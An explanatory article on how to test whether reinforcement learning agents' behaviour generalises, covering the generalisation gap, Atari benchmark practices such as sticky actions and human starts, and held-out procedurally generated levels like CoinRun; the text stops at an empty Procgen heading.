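# How to test whether a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour generalises across environments

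## What does it mean for a learned agent's behaviour to generalise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a video game, a physics simulator or a single level of either. Its behaviour generalises if the agent also does well in environments other than those it learned in. Generalisation matters in practice because a robot trained in simulation eventually has to work in a real room. It also matters for interpreting results, because two agents can reach the same high score after learning quite different things.

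### Agents, rewards and policies

At each step, the agent receives an observation (such as the pixels of a game screen) and chooses an action (such as a button press). The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward. Most tasks are divided into episodes, such as one attempt at a maze or one life in a game, and the environment resets after each episode.

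The return is the total reward from an episode. Researchers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The quicker route therefore earns the higher return.

The standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions, and R is the reward function. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and p is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Often the agent sees only part of the state, such as the nearest walls of a maze, and the process is then called partially observable.

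An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return in a given process, so a policy can be optimal in one maze regardless of what it would do in a different one.

### Why a score in the training environment is ambiguous

Two different policies could solve a maze that has twelve junctions and a reward of 1 at the exit. One is a memorised list of twelve turns, which the agent carries out without looking. The other looks at the walls and searches for the exit. Both reach the exit every time, so both have a return of 1. If a wall is moved so that the third turn on the list leads into a dead end, the memorised policy fails, while the searching policy still reaches the exit but takes a few more steps. Running a thousand more episodes in the original maze would not have revealed this difference.

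For years, researchers mostly tested agents in the same environments the agents had trained in. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) complained in *Gotta Learn Fast* that reinforcement learning research tends to "train on the test set" in this way. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) describe the same habit in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* and warn that the agent can memorise behaviour that earns high reward without acquiring the behaviour its designer wanted.

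Memorised lists can do surprisingly well on real benchmarks. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) includes an experiment with an algorithm named the Brute, which stores the histories it has met and follows the best sequence of actions found so far. In the Atari game Asterix, where the same actions always led to the same outcome, the Brute averaged 6,909 points. DQN, a neural network that learns from the screen, averaged 3,501. The experimenters then added a little randomness: at each step, with probability 0.25, the game repeated the agent's previous action in place of the new one. The Brute fell to 308 points and DQN only to 3,123. (The Brute was no match for DQN in every game, even without the randomness. In Beam Rider it scored 1,132 against 4,687.)

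Randomness of this kind exposes only the crudest memorisation. A third maze policy could be a table that holds the correct turn for every square of the training maze. If a slip takes the agent off its route, the table still gives the correct turn, so the policy would pass the test that the Brute failed. But the table is useless in a new maze. Murphy distinguishes generalising across the states of one process from generalising across processes, and only a test in other mazes gives evidence of the second.

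### Families of environments

Testing whether an agent's behaviour generalises requires first specifying which environments it should generalise to. The usual formalism is the contextual Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapts from earlier work. This formalism adds a set C of contexts, and a probability distribution over them, to an ordinary Markov decision process. A context c identifies one environment in the family, and might be a random seed, a layout, a colour scheme or a friction coefficient. It can change only between episodes. Fixing c gives one ordinary process, M_c, which in a game is a single level. In Procgen, a suite of games with algorithmically generated levels, the context is the seed given to the level generator. The agent may or may not be able to observe the context.

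The tester chooses two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing. For either set, define

J(π, set) = the average, over contexts c drawn from the set, of the expected return of π in M_c.

The test return is J(π, test). Kirk and colleagues deal with the zero-shot case, in which the agent gets no further training in the test environments, so its weights stay fixed. This still allows a policy with memory to adapt within one episode, for example by remembering a dead end in an unfamiliar maze and turning back.

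Contexts can change four parts of the process:

- **The starting state**, which includes the layout. In the maze, the walls and the exit move.
- **The dynamics.** The floor becomes slippery, so the same action has a different effect.
- **The appearance**, meaning the function from states to observations. The walls change colour and nothing else does.
- **The reward.** The agent must now fetch a key, where before it had to reach the exit.

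Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. They attribute the imbalance largely to engineering, since rearranging or repainting objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. When the reward varies, the agent usually needs some indication of the current goal, because otherwise no single policy could succeed in all the contexts.

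A claim that an agent generalises is incomplete unless it specifies what varied. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses contexts that change physical properties such as gravity or friction but keep the same reward function. An agent could pass such a test and still fail when the walls are a different colour.

Reinforcement learning poses a further difficulty that has no close parallel in ordinary supervised learning, such as training a classifier on labelled pictures. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021) shows that a limited number of training environments makes the problem partially observable in effect, even if the agent sees the full state of every environment, because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. In a maze, for example, a policy that treats every maze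 as one of its training mazes may keep walking into the same unfamiliar wall, while a policy that allows for its uncertainty would try another way after the first bump. The best behaviour in unfamiliar environments can therefore differ from the best behaviour in any environment whose layout the agent already knows.

### The generalisation gap

With the two averages in hand, the generalisation gap is a subtraction:

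gap(π) = J(π, train) − J(π, test)

Suppose an episode yields a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that average return equals the success rate. Here are three invented agents:

| Agent | Training levels | Test levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| B | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| C (random play) | 4% | 4% | 0 points |

B has a much smaller gap than A, but A does better on new levels. A is the better choice for levels like the test levels, because it will solve about five more in every hundred than B. C has a perfect gap but is worthless. The gap alone doesn't determine test return, because test return equals training return minus the gap.

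A's gap does indicate that much of its training success depended on something particular to the training levels. Such a gap can persist even after long training on many levels. In one experiment in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents had to find the goal in randomly generated square mazes, between 3 and 25 cells on a side, while seeing only the 9-by-9 patch around them. After 256 million steps of training, there was still a sizeable gap between performance on training and test mazes, even for agents trained on 20,000 different mazes.

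Kirk and colleagues do give a reason to prefer an agent like B. If the agent will be used somewhere new, a small gap offers some assurance that its performance there will stay close to its training performance. They point out that reinforcement learning benchmarks are often very unlike the tasks people eventually care about, so final benchmark performance is a less obvious measure than it is in supervised learning. The argument has some force, but it extrapolates from one change of levels. A lost 25 points and B lost 5 under that change, and the table doesn't show that B would also lose less under a different one.

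They therefore recommend looking first at test performance in specified settings, such as visual distraction, random dynamics or sparse reward, and using the gap as a secondary measure. The gap can break ties between agents with similar test returns, or inform a user who cares more about predictability than about the average. One reason they give is that the gap misleads in the ways C illustrates, and that its size may mean little where training and test rewards are not comparable. Test levels that happen to be easier than the training levels will also shrink it. The other reason is that the class of problems is so broad that a single general measure of progress probably does not exist. A change that improves generalisation to new colours might harm generalisation to new physics. Reporting the training and test averages, along with what varied between the two sets, avoids most of these problems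 and takes little extra work.

### Three claims of generality

People describe agents as "general" on the strength of three rather different results.

**One algorithm learns many games, with fresh training on each.** The researcher trains a separate policy for each game, starting from new weights, and records its score. The results can be impressive evidence about the learning procedure, but each policy is tested only on the game it was trained on, so it could be a table of memorised moves.

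**One trained policy works on new levels of its game.** This is the zero-shot test described above, in which the training and test contexts come from one family. The rules, the controls and usually the kinds of object stay the same.

**One trained policy works in different games.** The test environments may now differ in their states, actions and dynamics. A policy trained on one maze game may be unable to control a steering wheel in a driving game.

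None of these results can substitute for another. A good learning algorithm may produce policies that fail on new levels, and a policy that handles every level of one game may fail at a second game. A single network that plays well on the fifty games it trained on shows that one set of weights can hold fifty skills, but this isn't enough to establish the third claim.

Results on the Sonic the Hedgehog benchmark, built by Nichol and colleagues, show how easy it is to confuse the first two claims. The benchmark has 58 levels, 11 of them reserved for testing, and the agent can play each test level for a million steps and keep learning as it plays. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, averaged 1,489 points when it started from scratch on each test level and 3,128 when it started from a policy trained jointly on all the training levels. Human players averaged 7,438. Experience of other levels helped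 a great deal, but the weights kept changing during the test, so the result is about faster learning rather than a finished policy. In the same experiment, the zero-shot score hardly rose after the first few million steps of joint training, although the training took hundreds of millions of steps to converge.

Researchers who work on large language model agents now explicitly distinguish the second claim from the third. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) defines one kind of test that holds out tasks within an environment and another that holds out whole environments, with no overlap between the training and test sets in either case. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) used the harder second kind, training agents in a single environment and testing them in others that required different background knowledge and actions. In the unfamiliar environments, most of the trained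 agents did better than the untrained baseline and some did worse, but the gains were much smaller than in the training environment. The comparison with a baseline is essential because a language model already has considerable ability before reinforcement learning starts, so a respectable score in a new environment might not be due to the training at all.

### Why some assumption is always needed

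The contextual formalism places almost no restriction on what the environments in a family have in common. Kirk and colleagues regard this as deliberate and conclude that generalisation can be impossible without further assumptions. For example, an agent may open one of two identical doors. The reward is behind the left door in every training context and behind the right door in every test context, and nothing the agent observes distinguishes the two cases. A policy that learned the training rule perfectly scores 1 in training and 0 in the test, and no cleverer learning method could have done better from the same experience. If the test rule were equally likely to be "left" or "right", every policy would average one half.

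Anyone testing generalisation therefore has to assume some link between the training and test environments. The most common assumption is that both sets are random draws from the same distribution, as when a tester generates levels with one algorithm and sets some aside for testing. This assumption fails when an agent moves from a simulator to the real world, the case that motivates much of the work. The tester then has to assume something else, such as that only the appearance changes, or that the real friction lies within the range covered in training. Testing inside the training range is called interpolation, and testing outside it is called extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to handle values entirely outside the agent's experience. They argue that doing so will require prior knowledge, built-in structure or adaptation during the test.

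Malik and colleagues prove that close resemblance between environments does not guarantee that a policy for some of them will be easy to extend to the rest. They consider families in which any two environments have nearly the same rewards and transition probabilities, and in which one shared policy earns close to the best possible return from the starting state in every environment. In the worst case, finding a policy that generalises still takes an infeasible number of queries to the environments, although each environment is easy to solve by itself. They also give an efficient algorithm for families in which the shared policy is near-optimal from *every* state and all the environments have the same deterministic transitions. The worst-case result does not imply that ordinary families of game levels are as hard.

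Assuming more about how environments are related allows a more informative test. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) note that agents are usually tested by running them in many unseen environments and counting successes, which takes a lot of computation and does not identify the actions that led to a failure. Their method applies to families of tasks in which a fixed rule produces each task from the last. In one family, a car must get round an obstacle, and its start and goal both shift one unit to the left from each task to the next. They use successful demonstrations on a few tasks to train a second network whose output should fall steadily as an agent makes progress and turn negative in unsafe states. They then run an agent on new tasks and count the steps that violate this pattern. In their experiments, agents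 with fewer violations also solved more of the new tasks, and the violations showed where along the route an agent went wrong. The method works only where the tester can write down in advance how one environment leads to the next, which nobody can do for most games.

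## What does a high score across the Atari games show?

The Arcade Learning Environment lets a learning agent play several dozen video games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, through a software emulator. Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling introduced the suite in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) as a test of general competency, meaning that an agent should do well in as many games as possible without game-specific information. *OCAtari* (2023) describes Atari games as the most common environments for testing reinforcement learning algorithms. A high score across the suite is good evidence that an algorithm can learn many different games. It is much weaker evidence about the policies it produces, partly because each policy normally plays only one game and partly because the games replay identically.

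### The games and the rules of the benchmark

The agent usually receives the picture a human player would see, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 pixels high, with a palette of 128 colours. It chooses among 18 actions, which are the nine joystick positions with or without the button pressed. The reward is the points the agent earns, and its score is the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode.

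The suite is attractive as a test because its games vary a great deal, are interesting and hard enough to challenge people, and were made by independent companies. That independence guards against a subtle bias, since the games' programmers had no learning algorithm in mind, while a researcher who designs both an agent and its test may unintentionally build a test that suits the agent.

Bias can still enter through tuning. Before training, the researcher chooses the learning algorithm's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the discount factor. If the researcher adjusts them until the scores on all the games look good, the games no longer provide an independent test. The original ALE experiments therefore used five games for tuning and the other 50 for testing. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, some later researchers instead tuned on the whole suite, and some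 even tuned separately for each game.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, maintain that the games look and work so differently that nobody could feasibly overfit the suite by tuning alone. That seems right when every game shares one set of hyperparameters, but a single setting can still decide whether an agent masters a particular game. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, report that the R2D2 agent surpassed the human reference score in Skiing with a discount factor of 0.9999, but that the same value made learning very unstable across the full set of games and lowered the final results. A researcher who tuned each game separately could report the success in Skiing without lowering the results in other games.

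Smaller choices in the experimental setup also give the agent game-specific knowledge. Many researchers offer the agent only the actions that have an effect in the game it is playing. Many also end a training episode when the agent loses its first life, which can help it learn to avoid dying. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends giving the agent all 18 actions in every game and ending episodes only when the game is over.

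### A new network for every game

Researchers usually train a new network for each Atari game. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe the aim as having a single algorithm, with fixed hyperparameters, learn each game separately from the screen. For each game, they trained a network with about 1.5 million parameters for 200 million frames, or roughly 38 days of continuous play. Training each network took about a week on one graphics processor.

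A table of results for 57 games therefore describes at least 57 networks. It supports only the first of the three claims of generality in the previous section, that one algorithm learns many games. Splitting the games into tuning games and test games doesn't change this. The researcher tunes the algorithm without using the test games, but a separate network still trains on each test game before being scored on it.

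Researchers have also tried to transfer knowledge from one Atari game to another. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reviewed these attempts in 2017. The attempts had covered at most a dozen games, which tended to be similar, and generally needed an expert network for each game first.

### Scores relative to a human player

A point in one game is worth nothing in another, so researchers rescale the scores. The human-normalised score is

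(agent's score − random play's score) / (human's score − random play's score)

The human-normalised score is 0 for random play and 1 for the reference human, though many papers multiply it by 100 and report a percentage. For Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) lists 0 points for random play, 29.6 for the human and 33.3 for Double DQN, an algorithm by van Hasselt and colleagues. Double DQN's human-normalised score is therefore (33.3 − 0) / (29.6 − 0) = 1.125.

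In the same table, Double DQN scores 418.5 points in Breakout, against 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human, which gives it a normalised score of 14.5. The scale depends on how much room the human score leaves for improvement, so this doesn't mean that the algorithm is thirteen times better at Breakout than at Freeway. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098.1, the human scores −4,336.9 and the best possible score is −3,272, so even a perfect agent would get a normalised score of only 1.08. A few games like Breakout can therefore greatly raise an average over games.

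The reference human is also weaker than "human-level" suggests. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* identifies the reference for DQN, the agent that made the benchmark famous, as a professional games tester. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) collected the human world records for 58 of the games and put them on the usual scale, where the reference human scores 1. The median record scored about 44, while Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 2. On a scale where the world record counts as 1, Rainbow's median was 0.042.

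Part of that gap comes from time limits. Human players set their records over several hours, while researchers commonly stop an episode after 30 minutes, and sometimes after five. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, the agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. Several agents have nearly identical scores in Atlantis because they all survived until time ran out.

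### From DQN to Agent57, and the suite today

In results published in *Nature* in 2015, DQN reached human-level scores in many Atari games from the screen alone, with the same hyperparameters in every game. But its performance was very uneven. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that DQN's human-normalised scores were 17.1 in Boxing and 13.3 in Breakout, but only 0.15 in Bowling and 0.07 in Asteroids.

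Over the next five years, agents gradually passed the human reference in more games. R2D2 (2018) passed it in 52 of 57 games and MuZero (2019) in 51. In the games where such agents fell short, they often failed to learn at all. MuZero, for example, scored no better than random play in Venture. The difficult games included Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need hundreds of actions to find its first reward, and Skiing, where the penalty for a missed gate comes only at the end of the run.

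Agent57 passed the human reference in all 57 games in 2020. For each game, one network learns a family of policies that differ in how strongly they seek novelty and how much weight they give to later rewards, and a controller learns which of these policies to use. Agent57 passed the reference in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion. That is about 41 years of continuous play, whereas a person can learn the game in an afternoon. The result shows that one learning procedure can reach the human reference in every game in the suite, given enough experience, but it is little evidence of how readily any of the resulting policies would handle something unfamiliar.

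Later work reduced the amount of play an agent needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that its agent, MEME, averaged about 41,000 points in Alien after 200 million frames. In the same game, Agent57 scored about 3,100 after a billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists four leading agents whose median scores were only about 25% to 51% of the human world record.

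Researchers still use the suite to compare learning algorithms. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports results for four algorithms on 57 games, with five runs of each. The agents could use all 18 actions, episodes ended only at game over, and the games had sticky actions, a source of randomness explained below. It notes that most other work with sticky actions still limits the agent to a smaller set of actions chosen for each game, which should make the games easier. A new score and an older one may therefore come from noticeably different tests.

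### Determinism and the Brute

The original console had no source of random numbers, and the ALE resets each game to the same state. Unless the tester adds randomness, the same sequence of actions therefore always produces the same frames.

The Brute, the memorising algorithm from the previous section, exploits this systematically. It keeps a tree of everything that has happened so far. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node stands for one history of play. Learning proceeds as follows:

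1. The Brute starts the game and follows the most rewarding path in its tree, occasionally taking a random action.
2. When a random action leads to a history that is not yet in the tree, the Brute adds it.
3. At the end of the episode, the Brute works backwards along the path it has just taken and updates the value of each action.
4. It restarts the game and repeats the process.

In a deterministic game, the update in the third step is

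q̂(h, a) = r + γ max_b q̂(h′, b)

Here h is the history so far, a is the action, r is the reward that followed, h′ is the resulting longer history, and γ is the discount factor. The maximum runs over the possible next actions b, and an untried action counts as minus infinity. One trial of an action establishes its result, so q̂ is a return that the Brute can obtain again. The Brute also takes random actions less often in the parts of the tree that it has visited often. The search therefore concentrates on extending a few promising paths.

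The stored histories formally include the screen images as well as the actions. In a deterministic game, the images add no information because the actions determine them. So the Brute can get through a game without distinguishing a spaceship from the background.

In a 2015 extended abstract on the ALE, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues reported that this method beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* later compared the method with DQN on the five original tuning games, using a different evaluation protocol. The table shows average scores over the last 100 episodes of 50 million frames of training, first in the deterministic games and then with sticky actions.

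| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute roughly doubled DQN's score in Asterix and Space Invaders and lost badly in the other three.

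Agents can also come to depend on determinism without being designed to memorise. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) studied agents with evolved neural networks across 61 Atari games. Agents trained in deterministic games did significantly worse when mild randomness was added. Agents trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but were more robust to several kinds of disturbance.

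### Sticky actions

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* proposes sticky actions as the remedy. These are the random repeats described in the previous section. At every frame, the ALE has a 25% chance of repeating the last action instead of using the new one.

Suppose the agent has been moving left and now chooses right. The character has a 75% chance of turning at once, a 19% chance (0.25 × 0.75) of continuing left for exactly one more frame, and a 5% chance of continuing for exactly two. The average delay is a third of a frame. If the agent chooses the same action as before, a delay has no effect.

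A policy that takes the screen as input can usually correct for such delays, because it chooses each action based on where the character is now. A memorised list can't adjust, so after the first late change of action, the remaining actions are meant for positions the character is no longer in. If the list contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all 20 take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

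The scores in the table compare learning algorithms. The experimenters trained every agent from scratch with sticky actions switched on, so DQN's two scores in each game came from different networks. The result shows that DQN can learn without determinism, but not whether the networks trained on the deterministic games had memorised anything. Testing that would require adding the randomness after training, as Hausknecht and Stone did.

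Stricter rules also seem to lower some agents' scores more than the DQN columns suggest. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions and all 18 actions, and without the signal that a life had been lost. On a scale where the world record is 1, its median score was 0.026, compared with 0.042 in the original results. This drop is nearly as large as the improvement from DQN to Rainbow when both train under the same rules. Because three rules changed together, the comparison can't isolate the effect of sticky actions, and the team had enough compute for only one run on most of the games.

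### Random starts and random timing

Before sticky actions, researchers tried several other ways to break the determinism.

The simplest way to add randomness is the no-op start, which DQN's developers used. Each test episode begins with a random number of steps, up to a maximum of k, in which the agent does nothing. Enemies may have moved by the time the agent takes control, but in Freeway the wait has no effect. In other games it creates at most k + 1 different starting states, and after the start everything is as deterministic as before. A memorising algorithm can learn one sequence of actions for each starting state and use the opening images to tell which state it is in.

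Human starts place the agent at points taken from a person's game, often well beyond the opening. They test the agent in much more varied situations, but play is again deterministic from each point. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* concludes that methods like the Brute still perform well with either kind of start. This presumably assumes that the algorithm can practise from those starts. If the tester withholds them until training is over, an agent that memorises action sequences will have none to replay.

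Human starts can reveal weaknesses that sticky actions miss. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives DQN's human-normalised scores for both kinds of start:

| Game | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Amidar | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Asterix | 0.70 | −0.01 |
| Assault | 2.46 | 6.85 |
| Atlantis | 4.52 | 4.78 |

With human starts, DQN's score in Asterix fell from 70% of the way up the human scale to slightly below random play, yet it held up well in the same game in the sticky-action experiment. This is probably because a delay of a frame or two leaves the agent in situations close to those it knows, whereas a human start can put it in one it has never encountered. However, DQN's score in Assault nearly tripled with human starts. Human starts also have drawbacks. Choosing the states may introduce bias, and scores from different states are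 not directly comparable. For example, an agent that takes over a game of Pong near the end can no longer score the full 21 points.

Random frame skips disturb play throughout the episode. An agent normally chooses an action once every few frames, and the emulator repeats that action in between. With random skips, the number of repeats varies, so a memorised sequence soon loses its timing. Unlike with sticky actions, the agent's choice always takes effect immediately, but the agent can't react to anything that happens before its next decision. The method also works only for agents that skip frames.

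Another option is to replace the agent's action with a random one now and then, but this can be needlessly destructive. In Q\*bert, the character hops around a pyramid and can lose a life by hopping over the edge, so a single random action can be fatal. With sticky actions, an agent near the edge can release the joystick before the character lands, and the previous hop is then unlikely to repeat long enough to carry the character off. Sticky actions keep the game unpredictable for the whole episode without introducing moves the agent never chose, which is a good reason to prefer them as the default. Human starts remain useful as a second test.

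### Points without the purpose

In some games, an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop while neglecting what a human player would consider the main goal. Such an agent looks like a strong player because the benchmark counts only points. Neither human normalisation nor added randomness can correct for this mismatch between the score and the goal.

Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents in Tennis learn to do nothing, for example by never serving. An agent that never serves finishes with 0 points. Random play loses far more points than it wins and finishes below 0, so doing nothing earns a positive human-normalised score. Sticky actions don't expose this policy, because it works just as well when the previous action repeats.

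Many agents don't train on the score that appears in the results. DQN replaces every reward with −1, 0 or 1 according to its sign, so that one set of hyperparameters can be used for games with very different scoring. The agent then receives the same reward for hitting a target worth 500 points as for one worth 10. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* compares Double DQN, which trains on these clipped rewards, with a version that uses the full rewards and rescales them automatically. With the second version, the score rose from 5,409 to 49,066 in Centipede but fell from 5,809 to 775 in Chopper Command. The two versions differ in both clipping and rescaling, but the comparison shows how much a final score can depend on choices about reward that have little to do with skill at controlling the game.

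### What a high score under sticky actions leaves open

A high score under sticky actions shows that the policy uses the screen to adjust its actions rather than replaying a fixed sequence. It may still rely on the wrong parts of the screen, or respond to the screen in a way that works only in this version of the game.

Like the maze policy that stored a turn for every square, an Atari network could memorise a response to each familiar situation. The network's input includes the score display, so if an enemy always appears at a certain score, the network could learn to retreat at that score without learning to recognise the enemy. Sticky actions wouldn't remove this kind of cue, called a shortcut, which predicts reward in training although the task doesn't depend on it.

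Comparisons of trained agents confirm that scores are a poor guide to what the networks have learned. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collected networks trained by seven algorithms across 55 games, then trained a classifier to identify the algorithm from a single frame of play. The classifier's average accuracy measure, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.73 in Atlantis to 0.96 in several other games, so the algorithms were evidently leading their agents into recognisably different situations. In Seaquest, a submarine game, three of the algorithms tended to settle on the same inferior way of playing, while a fourth reached a different and higher-scoring part of the game. A table of scores would show that three agents did worse, but not that they shared a strategy.

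Such and colleagues also added increasing amounts of visual noise to the screen after training. Agents that learn a policy directly tended to lose a smaller share of their original scores than agents that choose actions by estimating each action's future reward. The second group started with higher scores, which complicates the comparison, but ranking the agents by score clearly didn't show which were more robust.

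Noise makes every part of the picture harder to read, so a tester can't use it to identify which cue a policy relies on. To expose a shortcut like the score display, the tester has to change only the suspected cue. The ALE's newer game modes and difficulty settings allow some changes of this kind, and HackAtari, a tool for modifying Atari games, allows more specific ones.

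## How are agents tested on levels they have not seen?

Adding randomness to a familiar game still leaves the agent in roughly familiar situations. A stricter test puts it in levels it has never played, which takes far more levels than people can easily design. Researchers therefore use procedural generation, which *DiscoGen* (2026) describes as creating levels automatically from rules instead of designing each one manually. Agents trained on a few hundred generated levels usually do much worse on new ones, and the gap often closes only after training on thousands. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of variation the generator produces.

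### Splitting levels by seed

A level generator uses a number called a random seed to determine all the details it generates, such as where the platforms go and which enemies appear. The same seed always gives the same level. To keep training and test levels separate, the tester trains the agent on a fixed set of seeds, such as 0 to 199, and then runs the zero-shot test on levels from other seeds.

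*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows this procedure with the same seeds and tests on an unlimited number of levels starting from seed 200.

Researchers were testing agents on held-out generated levels before any standard suite existed. In *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (2016), agents trained on 1,000 random maps and were then tested on 1,000 unseen maps of the same sizes and 1,000 larger ones. Agents trained on a few hand-designed levels did much worse. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on one level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level but often below random play on others. Training on four levels helped only slightly.

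### Memorising random mazes

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) measured how much a network can memorise. They used grid mazes containing objects that add or subtract reward, with a best possible return of 2.1 in every maze. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, in three designs of increasing difficulty. During training, a separate process kept playing the test mazes with the latest weights, without contributing to learning, so they could track training and test returns at the same time.

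Training return reached the optimum in every case, but test return varied widely. Test return was higher with more training mazes and lower with harder ones, and agents trained on 10 mazes did badly on the test in all three designs.

The researchers then randomised the rewards in the training mazes. They flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability *p*, and kept the flips the same each time a maze was reused. At *p* = 0.5, an object's appearance gives no clue to whether it is worth collecting, so an agent can do well only by recognising the maze and remembering which objects have positive rewards. With small training sets, the agents still came close to the optimum. Even with 10,000 of the hardest mazes and frequent flipping, their training returns were well above those of an untrained agent.

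This shows that such networks can memorise many levels, but not that they always do so when a general rule is available. Zhang and colleagues also found that sticky actions and random starts did not necessarily prevent or reveal memorisation, as one would expect from the table-based maze policy in the first section.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers at the AI company OpenAI built in 2018 to measure generalisation. A character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right, which provides the only reward. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the length of the level and the number of obstacles. (Since the coin is always at the end, new levels can't show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or just heading right, which a later section takes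 up.)

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* trained agents, in its main experiment, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply, of which each agent saw about 2 million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so agents with more levels got more variety but the same amount of practice. The experiment used two networks, a small one with the same design as DQN's and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five repeats.

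| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks were nearly perfect in training but failed on a third of new levels. On new levels, the deeper network did about as well as the small one after training on 100 levels and ten points better after training on 500, although a bigger network might be expected to memorise more and generalise worse. The gap between the small network's success on training levels and new levels narrowed partly because its training success fell by ten points as the number of training levels grew.

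The researchers then fixed the training set at 500 levels and tried several remedies from supervised learning on the deeper network:

- **A weight penalty** (L2 regularisation) discourages large weights. It noticeably reduced the gap.
- **Dropout** switches off random parts of the network during training. It also helped, but less, and needed twice as much training.
- **Data augmentation** alters the training images, here by covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours. It improved success on new levels.
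- **Batch normalisation** rescales the signals inside the network using statistics from each batch of training data. It gave a significant boost.

Combining the weight penalty, augmentation and batch normalisation was only slightly better than using one of them, so they may well address the same problem. Adding randomness during training, either by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones or by giving it a bonus for keeping its choices varied, helped more than any of these methods. This is compatible with the maze results, because randomness can reduce memorisation without eliminating it.

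The number of training levels an agent needs to perform as well on new levels depends heavily on the game. In the random mazes described in the first section, the deeper network with added memory needed about 128,000 training mazes before its success rates on training and new mazes were equal, at 99%. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins to collect, the gap between training and new levels had nearly disappeared by 25,600 training levels. The average training score in that game fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The researchers attribute the rise to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which lets an agent learn skills on some levels that help it with others.

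### Procgen

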